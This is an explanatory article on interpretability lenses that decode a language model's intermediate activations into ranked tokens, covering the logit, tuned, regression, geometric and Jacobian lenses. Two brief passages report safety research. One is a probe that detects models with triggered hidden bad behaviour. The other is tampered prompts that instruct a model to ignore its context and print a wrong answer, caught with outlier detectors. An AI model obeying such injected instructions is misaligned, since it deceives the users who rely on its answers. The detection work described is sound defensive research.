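# Single-token readers: how one activation of a language model is turned into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens

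## What does it mean to read an activation as tokens?

A single-token reader takes one activation from a language model and returns a ranked list of tokens, which are words and word fragments. An activation is the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer and one position in the text. If the activation comes from the middle of a model that is processing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the list may have *France* at the top, although the prompt never mentions France. The best-known readers are the logit lens (2020), the tuned lens (2023) and the Jacobian lens (2026). All three apply the last step of the model's computation, which normally produces its next word, to activations from earlier layers.

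### From text to scores

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The fixed list of all the tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for both open models. Many words still take several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

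The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. An activation can therefore depend only on its own token and earlier ones. The larger OpenAI model has 36 layers, and each activation has 2,880 numbers. A twenty-token prompt produces 720 activations, or about two million numbers, and a person can't tell what any of those numbers means by looking at it.

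What makes the numbers tractable is the way layers combine their work. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

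Here h_0 is the embedding and h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. Anything a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. An activation from a middle layer is therefore a partial sum of the vector that the model uses to produce its output. This is the main reason to expect that the output machinery might partly decode it.

The ordinary design adds every layer's update with a coefficient of exactly one, as the formulas in *Loopback Transformer* (2026) show. Some recent models depart from this plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream that is several times wider than usual, with learned mixing between its parts. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model, puts learned weights on the summaries of earlier blocks of layers, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). When a model carries several streams at once, anyone using a lens must first decide which combination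 of them counts as "the activation".

After the last layer come two more operations. Normalisation puts the vector on a standard scale. A common version divides it by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, the gain. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then turns the result into scores. It has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its row with the normalised vector: multiply matching entries and add up. Softmax converts the logits into positive shares that sum to one:

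share of token w = e^(score of w) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

At the final layer, these shares are the model's probabilities for the next token. A token's rank is its place when the scores are sorted from high to low.

Elhage and colleagues warn that W_U does not simply undo the embedding. If an embedding were multiplied by W_U without passing through any layer, the result could at best predict which token tends to follow, so *Barack* would raise the score of *Obama*. The rows of W_U represent tokens as possible next tokens, so a lens that uses W_U is also biased toward next-token predictions.

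### The general form of a lens

A lens applies this final step to an activation h from any layer, after a correction for the layer:

scores = W_U · norm(T h)

T is the layer's map, a square matrix that translates the layer's activations into the form the final layer uses. The lenses differ mainly in T. In the logit lens, T is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation h unchanged. The tuned lens uses a T trained, together with an added constant vector, to predict the model's final output. In the Jacobian lens, T is the average derivative of the final activations with respect to the layer's own. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens and the Jacobian lens are the same at the last layer, where the activations need no correction.

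The reader includes T because layer 10 may not store the idea of France along the direction that W_U associates with the token *France*. The residual stream has no built-in axes with fixed meanings, and later layers can turn one direction into another before the output. Using the identity for T assumes that the layer already uses the final layer's directions, which tends to be true late in the model and false early on.

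The formula can be boiled down further. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, do this for the Jacobian lens, and the same steps work for any matrix T. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens. The normalisation divides every token's score by the same positive number, so that division cannot change the order either. What remains is an inner product between h and one direction per token:

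score of w, up to a shared factor = ⟨d(w), h⟩, where d(w) = Tᵀ Γ u_w

In this expression u_w is the token's row of W_U and Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains. The direction d(w) is the token's lens vector. To read an activation as tokens, then, is to compare it with one fixed direction for every entry in the vocabulary and sort the results. (The tuned lens's constant vector adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each token.)

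### Four tokens in two dimensions

As a toy example of the whole procedure, suppose activations have two entries instead of thousands, the vocabulary has four tokens, T is the identity and there is no normalisation. Let the activation be h = (2, 1).

| Token | Token vector | Score | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *France* | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 | 47% |
| *Paris* | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 38% |
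| *the* | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 14% |
| *dog* | (−1, 0) | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −2 | 1% |

The readout is *France*, *Paris*, *the*, *dog*. If T instead halves the second entry, so that T h = (2, 0.5), *Paris* still scores 2 but *France* drops to 1.9, and the readout begins with *Paris*. Changing only the lens can therefore change the top token for the same activation.

The 47% in the first readout is *France*'s share of a fixed total, not the probability that the model is thinking of France. This share depends heavily on the other tokens in the vocabulary. Deleting *Paris* raises it to 76% without changing the activation. Shares also treat tokens as mutually exclusive, which is right for a next word, since only one token can come next, but wrong for concepts, since an activation can carry both France and Paris. The share also depends on the activation's length. Doubling h to (4, 2) leaves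 its direction and the ranking unchanged but raises *France* to 57%. Dividing h by its root mean square, with every gain set to one, removes this dependence and gives 41%.

At the final layer, a token's share can be read as a probability because training has pushed the model's shares towards the frequencies of real next tokens. Training did not do this for the logit lens at layer 10. Even a perfectly calibrated share would be the probability that a token comes next, not the probability that a concept is present. For most purposes, the rank is safer to use than the share.

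But a token can rank high even if its vector wasn't used to build the activation. The activation (2, 1) is two parts *Paris* plus one part *the*. Earlier layers could have built it from those two vectors alone, and *France* would still come first, because its vector points partly in the direction of each. The same activation is also about 1.67 parts *France* plus 0.67 parts *Paris*. When there are more token vectors than dimensions, there is more than one way to write an activation as a sum of them. Real models have far more tokens per dimension than the toy example, with roughly seventy for every dimension of the residual stream in gpt-oss-120b. A high rank therefore shows that the activation points in a token's direction, but not how earlier layers produced it.

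### Layers by positions

A model produces an activation at each layer and position of a prompt, and each activation gives its own list of tokens. Researchers usually arrange these lists in a grid and print only the top token in each cell. The grid below extends the toy model to three layers and two positions from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The numbers are invented, and the tokens come from the logit lens without normalisation.

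| Position | Embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tower* | *dog* (−0.4, 0.3) | *France* (1.0, 1.2) | *France* (2.0, 1.0) | *the* (0.2, 2.0) |
| *in* | *the* (0.1, 0.8) | *the* (0.2, 1.2) | *France* (1.5, 1.5) | *Paris* (3.2, 0.3) |

The row for *Tower* is a running sum. Layer 1 adds (1.4, 0.9), layer 2 adds (1.0, −0.2) to reach the (2, 1) used earlier, and layer 3 adds (−1.8, 1.0), after which the top token is *the*. So *France* is the top token in the middle of the row but never the output at that position. There is no reason to interpret the *dog* at the start, since some token always ranks first and *dog* does so here with a score of only 0.4. In the lower row, *France* appears one layer later than it did at *Tower*. This is consistent with attention having copied it across but doesn't establish it, since layer 2 might have produced *France*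 at *in* in some other way.

Real grids look similar but are larger. In PatchLens, each row is a position and each column is a layer. Darker shading marks a higher softmax share, and clicking a cell opens its ranked list. For the Eiffel Tower prompt on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the layer-20 activation at *Tower* ranks *France* first and *Paris* third, but a grid of top tokens would show only *France* in that cell. The Jacobian lens viewer from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoids this problem by letting the user pick a token and see its rank in every cell.

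Newcomers find these grids harder to read than they look. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop on the logit lens for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who struggled to connect the grid with the residual stream and were confused to learn that a model predicts a next token at every position. Each row has its own prediction, so the last cell in the row for *Tower* is a guess at the word after "Tower", and only the last cell of the last row continues the whole prompt. If the expected answer spans several tokens, that final cell holds only part of it. A stray space at the end of the prompt can also change the prediction.

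One of the students tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found *steward* ranked high in several layers before the output settled on *co*, presumably the start of "copilot". The student was rightly unsure what general conclusion to draw, since a grid describes only one prompt and shows what is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it. Later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and information the output depends on may never reach the top of any list.

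### How a lens differs from a probe

Before lenses became popular, researchers usually used probes to find out what an activation contains. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples of one property, such as part of speech or sentiment. A linear probe computes the inner product of the activation and a learned direction, which is almost exactly what a lens does for one token. Gurnee and colleagues use single lens vectors as probes, scoring an activation against only one word.

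Probes and lenses differ mainly in where their directions come from. A probe's direction comes from labels, so somebody has to suspect a property before looking for it. A lens takes its directions from W_U and T, one for every token, so it can turn up a word that nobody thought to check. But a probe can detect properties that no single token names. Barez and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. When they projected new activations onto this direction, a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time. It is hard to think of a single token that would name the state this direction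 detects.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a sufficiently powerful probe trained on labels may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activation. The standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. The logit lens avoids this problem because it has no trained parts beyond the model's own. The tuned lens does not avoid it entirely, since it learns its T from examples of the model's output. Both probes and lenses can pick up leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, so finding information in an activation does not show that the model uses it.

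Multi-token readers return phrases or sentences instead of ranking a fixed list of tokens, often by passing the activation to a language model that generates text about it. For the concept *black hole*, a lens can only list *black* or *hole* as separate tokens. A multi-token reader can produce the full phrase, but it can also produce a fluent phrase that the activation does not support.

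## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens work?

With T set to the identity matrix, as in the logit lens, the general formula shrinks to

scores = W_U · norm(h)

The tuned lens, which came three years later, grew out of the failures of this simple version.

### The first readings, on GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, Google's model for filling in masked words, had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. The post examines the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2.

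At each position, nostalgebraist compared every layer's list with the model's final one. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later ones tended to give words of the right part of speech or register, and the layers after that gave good continuations, though at some positions one of these stages was missing. By the middle of the network the token that would finish first was usually near the top already, even if the order of the leading candidates still changed. The early favourites were often wrong in a sensible way:

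| Text so far | Early top token | Final top token | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… GPT-3, an aut" | *oreceptor* | *oregressive* | *oregressive* |
| "… model with 175" | *million* | a comma | *billion* |

The second row shows that later layers don't always improve a prediction. *Million* is wrong, but it is closer to *billion* than a comma is.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so applying the logit lens to a bare embedding returns roughly the input token. After a single layer, the lists already looked more like the output than the input, and they then moved fairly smoothly towards the final list. This early shift surprised nostalgebraist most, because one might expect a gradual change from input to output across the layers. In a follow-up check, however, the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is low but far better than chance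 in a vocabulary of 50,000.

Another test used a passage that contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted *plasma* after the repeated phrase, but the word ranked far down the list there until the very last layers. At the position where *plasma* first occurred, its rank stayed strikingly high. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens at their own positions so that later layers can retrieve them. If so, the grid shows no sign of *plasma* at the final position for most of the network because the relevant information is still at the earlier position.

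### Why no correction can be enough

The logit lens was not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its activations at every layer, and the lens would then output meaningless tokens. In the toy model of the previous section, a quarter turn takes the activation (2, 1) to (−1, 2). This loses no information, and the next layer could reverse it, but the readout changes from *France*, *Paris*, *the*, *dog* to *the*, *dog*, *France*, *Paris*.

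Two features of ordinary training discourage such rotations. First, a layer returns h + F(h), where F is the part it learns, so h stays the same if F = 0, but rotating h requires an F that cancels the old vector and adds a new one. Second, developers usually train with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the penalty, while one change of size 1 adds 1, so training favours many small steps over a single big one.

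Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put the same point as an equation:

final scores = W_U · norm(h + everything the later layers add)

The logit lens sets the additions from later layers to zero. This is harmless when those additions are small or mostly strengthen the tokens already ranked highest.

Some evidence suggests that layers do refine a running prediction in this way. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, with the gradient of the model's prediction error, which is the direction in which the error grows fastest. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly against the gradient in 95% of cases or more. The alignment was weak, though, with a cosine no larger than 0.05 in size, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient.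 That is far more than chance would give in so many dimensions, but much of each update could still serve purposes other than immediately improving the next-token prediction.

They also deleted the model's layers one at a time. Deleting the first layer seriously damaged the model's predictions, but deleting any other single layer made almost no difference. This fits the sudden jump after GPT-2's first layer and suggests that neighbouring layers store information in much the same form, though it is weaker evidence about layers that are thirty steps apart.

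### Drift and bias

Small changes between layers add up, so distant layers can represent the same idea along different directions. This is called representation drift. Belrose and colleagues measured it by comparing layers' covariance matrices, which record the directions in which a layer's activations vary and by how much. In Pythia 12B, these matrices grew steadily less similar as the distance between layers increased. This pattern was visible only after they removed two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 and vary so much that they dominate the matrices. The final layer's covariance often differs sharply even from that of the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it reads every layer as if it were the final one.

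The logit lens works better on some models than on others. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the lens, which helped only partly. On the multilingual model BLOOM and the smallest of Meta's OPT models, the top token in more than half the layers was often the *input* token, whereas in GPT-2 the input token vanished at once. In 2020 nostalgebraist had speculated that GPT models work mostly in "predictive space" from the first layer on. The results on later models suggest that this described GPT-2, or the logit lens's output on GPT-2, and not transformers in general.

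The logit lens is still unreliable at early layers in newer settings, such as language models fitted with adapters that feed them images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a test of whether the token *dog* outscored *cat* on patches of dog photographs, and whether it wrongly did so on patches of cat photographs. With the logit lens, *dog* outscored *cat* even on cat patches until about layer 45, because the scores reflected a constant preference for *dog* regardless of the picture.

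Belrose and colleagues had found the same kind of constant bias toward certain tokens in text. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample, both for the logit lens at a given layer and for the model's real output. If the lens were unbiased, the two averages would match, even if individual readouts were wrong. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions. The average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the paper differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, a token can rise in the ranking from one layer to the next simply because the lens's bias changes, so a grid of logit-lens readouts does not reliably show how the model changes its prediction in response to evidence.

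### Hewitt's objection

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt argues that the residual stream isn't linear in anything that would help justify the logit lens. Hewitt is responding to people who go further than saying the lens tends to work. They argue that the residual stream is linear because layers add their updates, and that W_U can therefore decode a partial sum just as it decodes the whole.

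Hewitt doesn't dispute the sum, but for its linearity to be useful, adding a vector v at layer 10 would have to shift the final activation by v, or by some simple function of v. Instead, the addition changes the input to every later layer, and each layer responds through its normalisation and MLP, which are both nonlinear, and through attention, which brings in other positions. The later terms of the sum therefore change too, in ways one can't predict from the sum alone. Hewitt adds that even a network with no residual connections can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest layer and zero on the others, so every network is linear if this is all linearity means.

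A linear reader can approximate a layer well over one range of inputs and fail over another. Suppose the activation is a single number, h, and the one remaining layer adds the square of its input, so the final value is h + h². Activations of 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 6 and 12, and the best straight line through those points misses each by less than 0.7. Activations of −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 become 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. The best line through these points is flat, so a linear reader would predict the same final value for every activation.

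*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives this leftover error a general formula. Write f(h) for the final activation that the later layers produce from h, μ for the average activation, and W\* for the best possible matrix. The error is then

ε² = average of ‖ f(h) − (average of f(h) + W\*(h − μ)) ‖²

Any lens that tries to reconstruct the final activation with one fixed linear map per layer has a minimum error that training cannot remove, because a linear map cannot reproduce a nonlinear relationship.

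Hewitt still accepts that the model's predictions are log-linear at the last layer, since only W_U and softmax remain after the normalisation, and that the experimental results hold. Residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions in which added vectors carry through to the output, which may be why the logit lens and similar methods work as often as they do. Hewitt argues that those results have to be judged on their own. That seems right, because GPT-2, GPT-Neo and BLOOM all add their updates in the same way, yet the lens works well on only one of them.

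### Training a map for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes two repairs. The first deals with the missing later layers. Their updates don't average out to zero, so replacing them with zero hands the unembedding matrix a kind of vector it never normally receives. The tuned lens adds a learned constant vector b instead. The second repair deals with drift, by multiplying the activation by a learned matrix A. Each layer has its own A and b:

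scores = W_U · norm(A h + b)

In the rotated toy example, A would learn the quarter turn back, and the readout would again begin with *France*.

Training adjusts A and b to make the lens's shares q match the model's final probabilities p. The loss is the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens w of p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) )

This loss is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when q assigns low probability to tokens that have high probability under p. If the model's final output gives *Paris* 80% and *France* 20% while the lens gives each 50%, the loss is about 0.28 bits.

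The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, not the word that comes next in the text. When the model is about to make a mistake, the lens has to learn to predict that mistake. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model itself hasn't learned, a known danger with probes trained on true labels.

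The tuned lens was trained, where possible, on held-out data from the model's own training collection, cut into chunks of 2,048 tokens. GPT-2 and BLOOM had no public held-out data, so their lenses were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. Every map started as the identity, which made the tuned lens identical to the logit lens before training. Training ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

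The tuned lens has fewer parameters to train partly because it keeps the model's own W_U. For the largest version of GPT-2, A has about 2.6 million entries, while a separate unembedding matrix would have about 80 million for each layer. When Belrose and colleagues tried training a new unembedding matrix, it took considerably longer and the predictions were often worse.

### The 2023 results

The tuned lens clearly succeeded by its own standard. Across models of up to 20 billion parameters, its predictions were far less biased than the logit lens's and had much lower perplexity, meaning they generally gave the real next token a higher probability. It also produced plausible tokens from early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens had failed.

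The maps were also fairly portable. A map trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss. It did worse where the layers' covariances differed more (a rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the drift explanation. Maps trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers made from it. They did at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on general text and not significantly worse on chat conversations.

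Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens's predictions across layers could be used to detect tampered prompts. They added an instruction to multiple-choice prompts telling Pythia 12B to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer, then tried to identify these prompts with outlier detectors trained only on normal ones. On five of nine tasks, the better detector was perfect or nearly so. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it rated a tampered prompt as more unusual than a normal one only 73% of the time. The logit lens did worse on most tasks. But a simpler method, which measured how unusual the middle layer's activations were without decoding any tokens, did about as well as the tuned lens overall, and the tuned lens clearly beat it on only one task. The experiment therefore shows that the predictions are useful for detecting tampered prompts, but not that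 reading activations as tokens is the best way to do it.

They had more success measuring how hard an example is. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the layer at which the top answer stopped changing and the point in training at which the model's answer did. Questions that the model learned late also tended to settle in later layers. This relationship was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on eight of eleven tasks. On one of them, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was positive with the tuned lens (0.585) and negative with the logit lens (−0.340).

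A trained map might rely on patterns in the activation that the model does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction. The procedure searches for the direction whose removal changes the tuned lens's output the most. Removing a direction means replacing the activation's component along it with that component's average value. The procedure then searches for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, it removes each direction from the activation while the model runs and measures how much the model's output changes.

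At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model, though even directions that barely affected the lens had a measurable effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens draws on information the model uses, but it doesn't test whether the top token describes that information well.

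### Skipping to the answer

The tuned lens's training loss penalizes it for showing intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to work out *Mars* before it can answer *red*. *Mars* is not the next token, so any probability the lens gives *Mars* raises the loss. A perfectly trained tuned lens would output *red* at every layer, even where the model is still working out *Mars*.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, reports something close to this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt with exactly these steps, the tuned lens ranked *red* first from layer 38 onwards. (The layer numbers appear to be percentages of the model's depth.) The logit lens gave fragments such as *vah* and *valea* until about layer 58, then *Mars*, and then *red*. The tuned lens gave the next letter on a protein sequence, and whitespace on a poem and on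 a face drawn in punctuation marks. The intermediate words sometimes appeared in its lists, but predictions of the output ranked above them.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early activations contain clues about what *kind* of token is coming, such as a colour, and that the tuned lens outputs the most likely token of that kind. It can do this before the model has identified the planet, just as a person who hears "the colour of" can guess *red* without hearing the rest. The early *red* therefore doesn't prove that the model had found the answer by layer 38.

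*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* calls the tuned lens's objective correlational rather than causal, because the loss rewards any pattern that correlates with the output, whether or not later layers use that pattern to produce the output. The Jacobian lens replaces this objective with an average derivative, which measures how the output responds when the activation changes.

Whether the skipping is a defect depends on what the lens is used for. Finding out how early the output becomes predictable calls for a predictor, and Gurnee and colleagues confirm that the tuned lens matches the model's real output more closely than the other two main lenses at every depth. For finding the steps on the way to an answer, they report that it has given them no useful information beyond what the other two provide.

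### A constant in the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the tuned lens's learned vector for each vocabulary token with the logit lens's vector in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The cosine similarity was around 0.9, so both lenses compared the activation with nearly the same directions. Yet their readouts hardly ever agreed, almost entirely because of b, the added constant. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the gap between the readouts fell almost to zero.

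In these layers, A was effectively the identity, and the trained lens was a logit lens with a constant added. The constant can improve the lens's average prediction by favouring tokens that are common in general, but it is the same for every prompt, so it gives no information about what the model is doing with a particular text. The low early-layer perplexities of 2023 may therefore not mean that the trained lens read more from the activation. However, the 2023 models were smaller and older, and their maps may not have had the same flaw.

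### Shortcuts fitted by regression

A method from the same month as the tuned lens helps with that question, because it has no constant. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a matrix that predicts the activation at one layer from the activation at an earlier one. For GPT-2 they collected activations from 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, one random position per sentence, and chose the matrix A that minimised

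sum of ‖ A h_ℓ − h_m ‖²

where ℓ is the earlier layer and m the later one. When m is the last layer, applying W_U to the result gives a lens. This is ordinary linear regression, so it takes much less computing than the tuned lens's training. It also aims at a different target. The tuned lens only has to get the output probabilities right, while the regression has to match the whole final activation, including any parts that hardly affect the output.

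In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the regression lens's top token matched the model's final top token 28–45% of the time. Until layer 44, its match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. At least in GPT-2, a linear map seems to extract real information about the text from the early layers. A matrix can partly imitate a constant if all activations share a large common component, but a truly constant readout would give the same token at every position, and it is unlikely that any single token is GPT-2's top prediction in 28% of cases. These match rates don't show how much of the information goes beyond the current word and what usually follows it.

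The gain was even larger in BERT. In its first ten layers, the logit lens almost never gave a token that the model ranked highly, while the regression lens did so in 8–52% of cases, depending on the layer and how strict the test was. Yom Din and colleagues also checked by hand whether the top five tokens at each layer fitted grammatically into 50 sentences. 85.4% of the regression lens's tokens fitted, compared with 52.8% of the logit lens's. Both tests measure how plausible the predictions of the missing word are, and the regression is fitted to predict the final activation, so there is no reason to expect it to show intermediate steps better than the tuned lens does.

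*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) makes the shortcut much smaller by adding a bottleneck one hundredth as wide as the activation. In the largest GPT-2, this reduces the activation's 1,600 numbers to 16. The smaller map takes little memory and compute, which suits its purpose of stopping a model's computation early. But it severely limits interpretation, because a change in the activation that leaves those 16 numbers the same doesn't affect the lens's output.

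### Using the model's own layers

The geometric lens requires no training. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, send the activation through the model's remaining layers but restrict each attention step to the activation's own position. The result is the token the model would predict if it received no further information from the rest of the prompt. Because these layers are nonlinear, the geometric lens has no fixed map for each layer and no fixed vector for each token. It therefore isn't a lens in the strict sense used here, and Hewitt's objection doesn't apply to it. It also has to run the rest of the network for every cell of the grid, while the other methods need one or two matrix multiplications.

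Ma and Wolfinger found a change in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 32 layers, that the logit lens did not show. On the prompt "The capital of France is", the top token between layers 20 and 25 was *Paris* without a leading space, which is the right city but the wrong token after "is". The version with a space became the top token in the last layers. They suggest that the model first retrieves the fact and then fits it to the grammar.

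They also tried to recover facts that a misleading prompt had kept out of the model's output. One prompt describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. Phi-2 almost always answers with one of the two cities from the story. At layer 20, the geometric lens ranked *Paris* first for 56% of these prompts and the logit lens for 5%. Patchscopes, a method that inserts the activation into a second prompt and has a model continue from there, recovered the answer for 55%. The advantage varied a lot. With London as the right answer, the geometric lens reached 61% on Gemma-2-2B but only 6% on the larger Gemma-2-9B.

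These comparisons somewhat favor the geometric lens. Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 because their own method had tended to give factually correct tokens around there. They left out the tuned lens because it needs training. They also left out the Jacobian lens because its results depend on a chosen sparsity level, but that level matters only for splitting an activation into several lens vectors, not for producing the ranked list. A more serious concern is that their method confines the model's attention to one position. In normal use the later layers also attend to other positions, so the model is running under conditions it was hardly trained for. This casts doubt on Ma and Wolfinger's claim that the returned token is the true meaning of the activation, which they base on the fact that the model's own weights determine it.

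## How does the Jacobian lens work, and what do later versions correct?

Like the regression lens, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) replaces the rest of the model with one matrix per layer, but its matrix records how the final activations respond to small changes in an earlier activation. Researchers at Anthropic published the method on July 6, 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

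### An average of derivatives

Suppose a researcher adds 0.01 to one entry of the activation at layer 10 and position 5, then lets the model finish its computation. The final activation at position 5 shifts slightly, and so do those at later positions, because attention can bring them information from position 5. The final activations at earlier positions stay the same. Dividing each shift by 0.01 approximates a derivative, the rate at which one number changes with another.

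A Jacobian is the table of all these rates for one pair of positions. The entry in row i and column j tells how fast entry i of the final activation changes with entry j of the earlier one. The J-lens matrix for a layer is the average of many such tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, source positions t, and target positions t′ ≥ t

The change happens at the source position, and its effect appears at the target position, which is either the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, so each layer's matrix averages over about 8.3 million Jacobians.

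To read an activation, the lens uses J_ℓ as the layer's map T:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

There is something odd about this formula. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies J_ℓ by the whole activation. If μ is the layer's average activation, then

J_ℓ h = J_ℓ μ + J_ℓ (h − μ)

The first term is the same for every prompt, so it always favours the same tokens. The J-lens therefore has a constant much like the tuned lens's b, except that this one is not trained.

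### The algorithm and its cost

Nobody computes the 8.3 million Jacobians one by one. The procedure relies on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which works backwards from one number at the output and finds its derivative with respect to everything that came before. For each prompt:

1. Run the model and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Pick one entry of the final activation, such as the first, and add up its values at all positions to get a single number.
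3. Backpropagate from that number. One backward pass gives its derivatives with respect to the activations at every layer and position.
4. At each layer, average these derivatives over the source positions. The result is one row of that layer's matrix.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other entry of the final activation.

The last step is to average each layer's matrices over all the prompts.

For a model with 2,880 numbers per activation, such as gpt-oss-120b, this takes 2,880 backward passes per prompt, or 2.88 million for 1,000 prompts, though software can run many of them at once. Treating each target position separately, instead of adding them up in step 2, would take up to 128 times as many passes. The result for each layer is a matrix of about 8.3 million numbers. Once this matrix is computed, reading an activation takes only one more matrix multiplication than the logit lens.

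Far fewer prompts may be enough. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten prompts was better at finding hidden concepts in Sonnet 4.5 than the logit lens and the tuned lens, and that more prompts improved it only modestly.

The pseudocode doesn't quite match the formula, because it sums over target positions where the formula averages. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to the Mamba family of recurrent models, also defines it with a sum. Whether this matters depends on how one takes the average. A three-token prompt has six pairs: three with the first token as source, two with the second and one with the third. The pseudocode adds up all six Jacobians and divides by three, the number of sources, while an average over all pairs would divide by six. The two matrices differ only by a factor of two, and the model's final normalisation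 cancels any such factor, as Gong and colleagues' formula for it shows.

But one could also average over the targets of each source first, and then over the sources. The third token's only pair would then count for a third of the total, and each of the first token's pairs for a ninth. This gives a different matrix, which could produce different readouts. Anyone who compares two J-lenses for the same model should check which average each one uses.

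The definition also leaves other choices open. The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noisy artifacts to the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the last layer mostly calibrates the next-token prediction. They also tried holding the attention patterns fixed. A small change in an activation can alter both which positions later layers attend to and what information they take from those positions, and fixing the patterns leaves only the second effect. Other variants replaced the mean with the median or skipped the first few tokens of each prompt.

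These variations didn't change the results much. The mean with the second-to-last layer found slightly more hidden concepts, and fixing the attention patterns could make ablations along the lens vectors more disruptive. So the readouts on Sonnet 4.5 don't seem to depend on one particular way of computing the lens.

### Why average over contexts?

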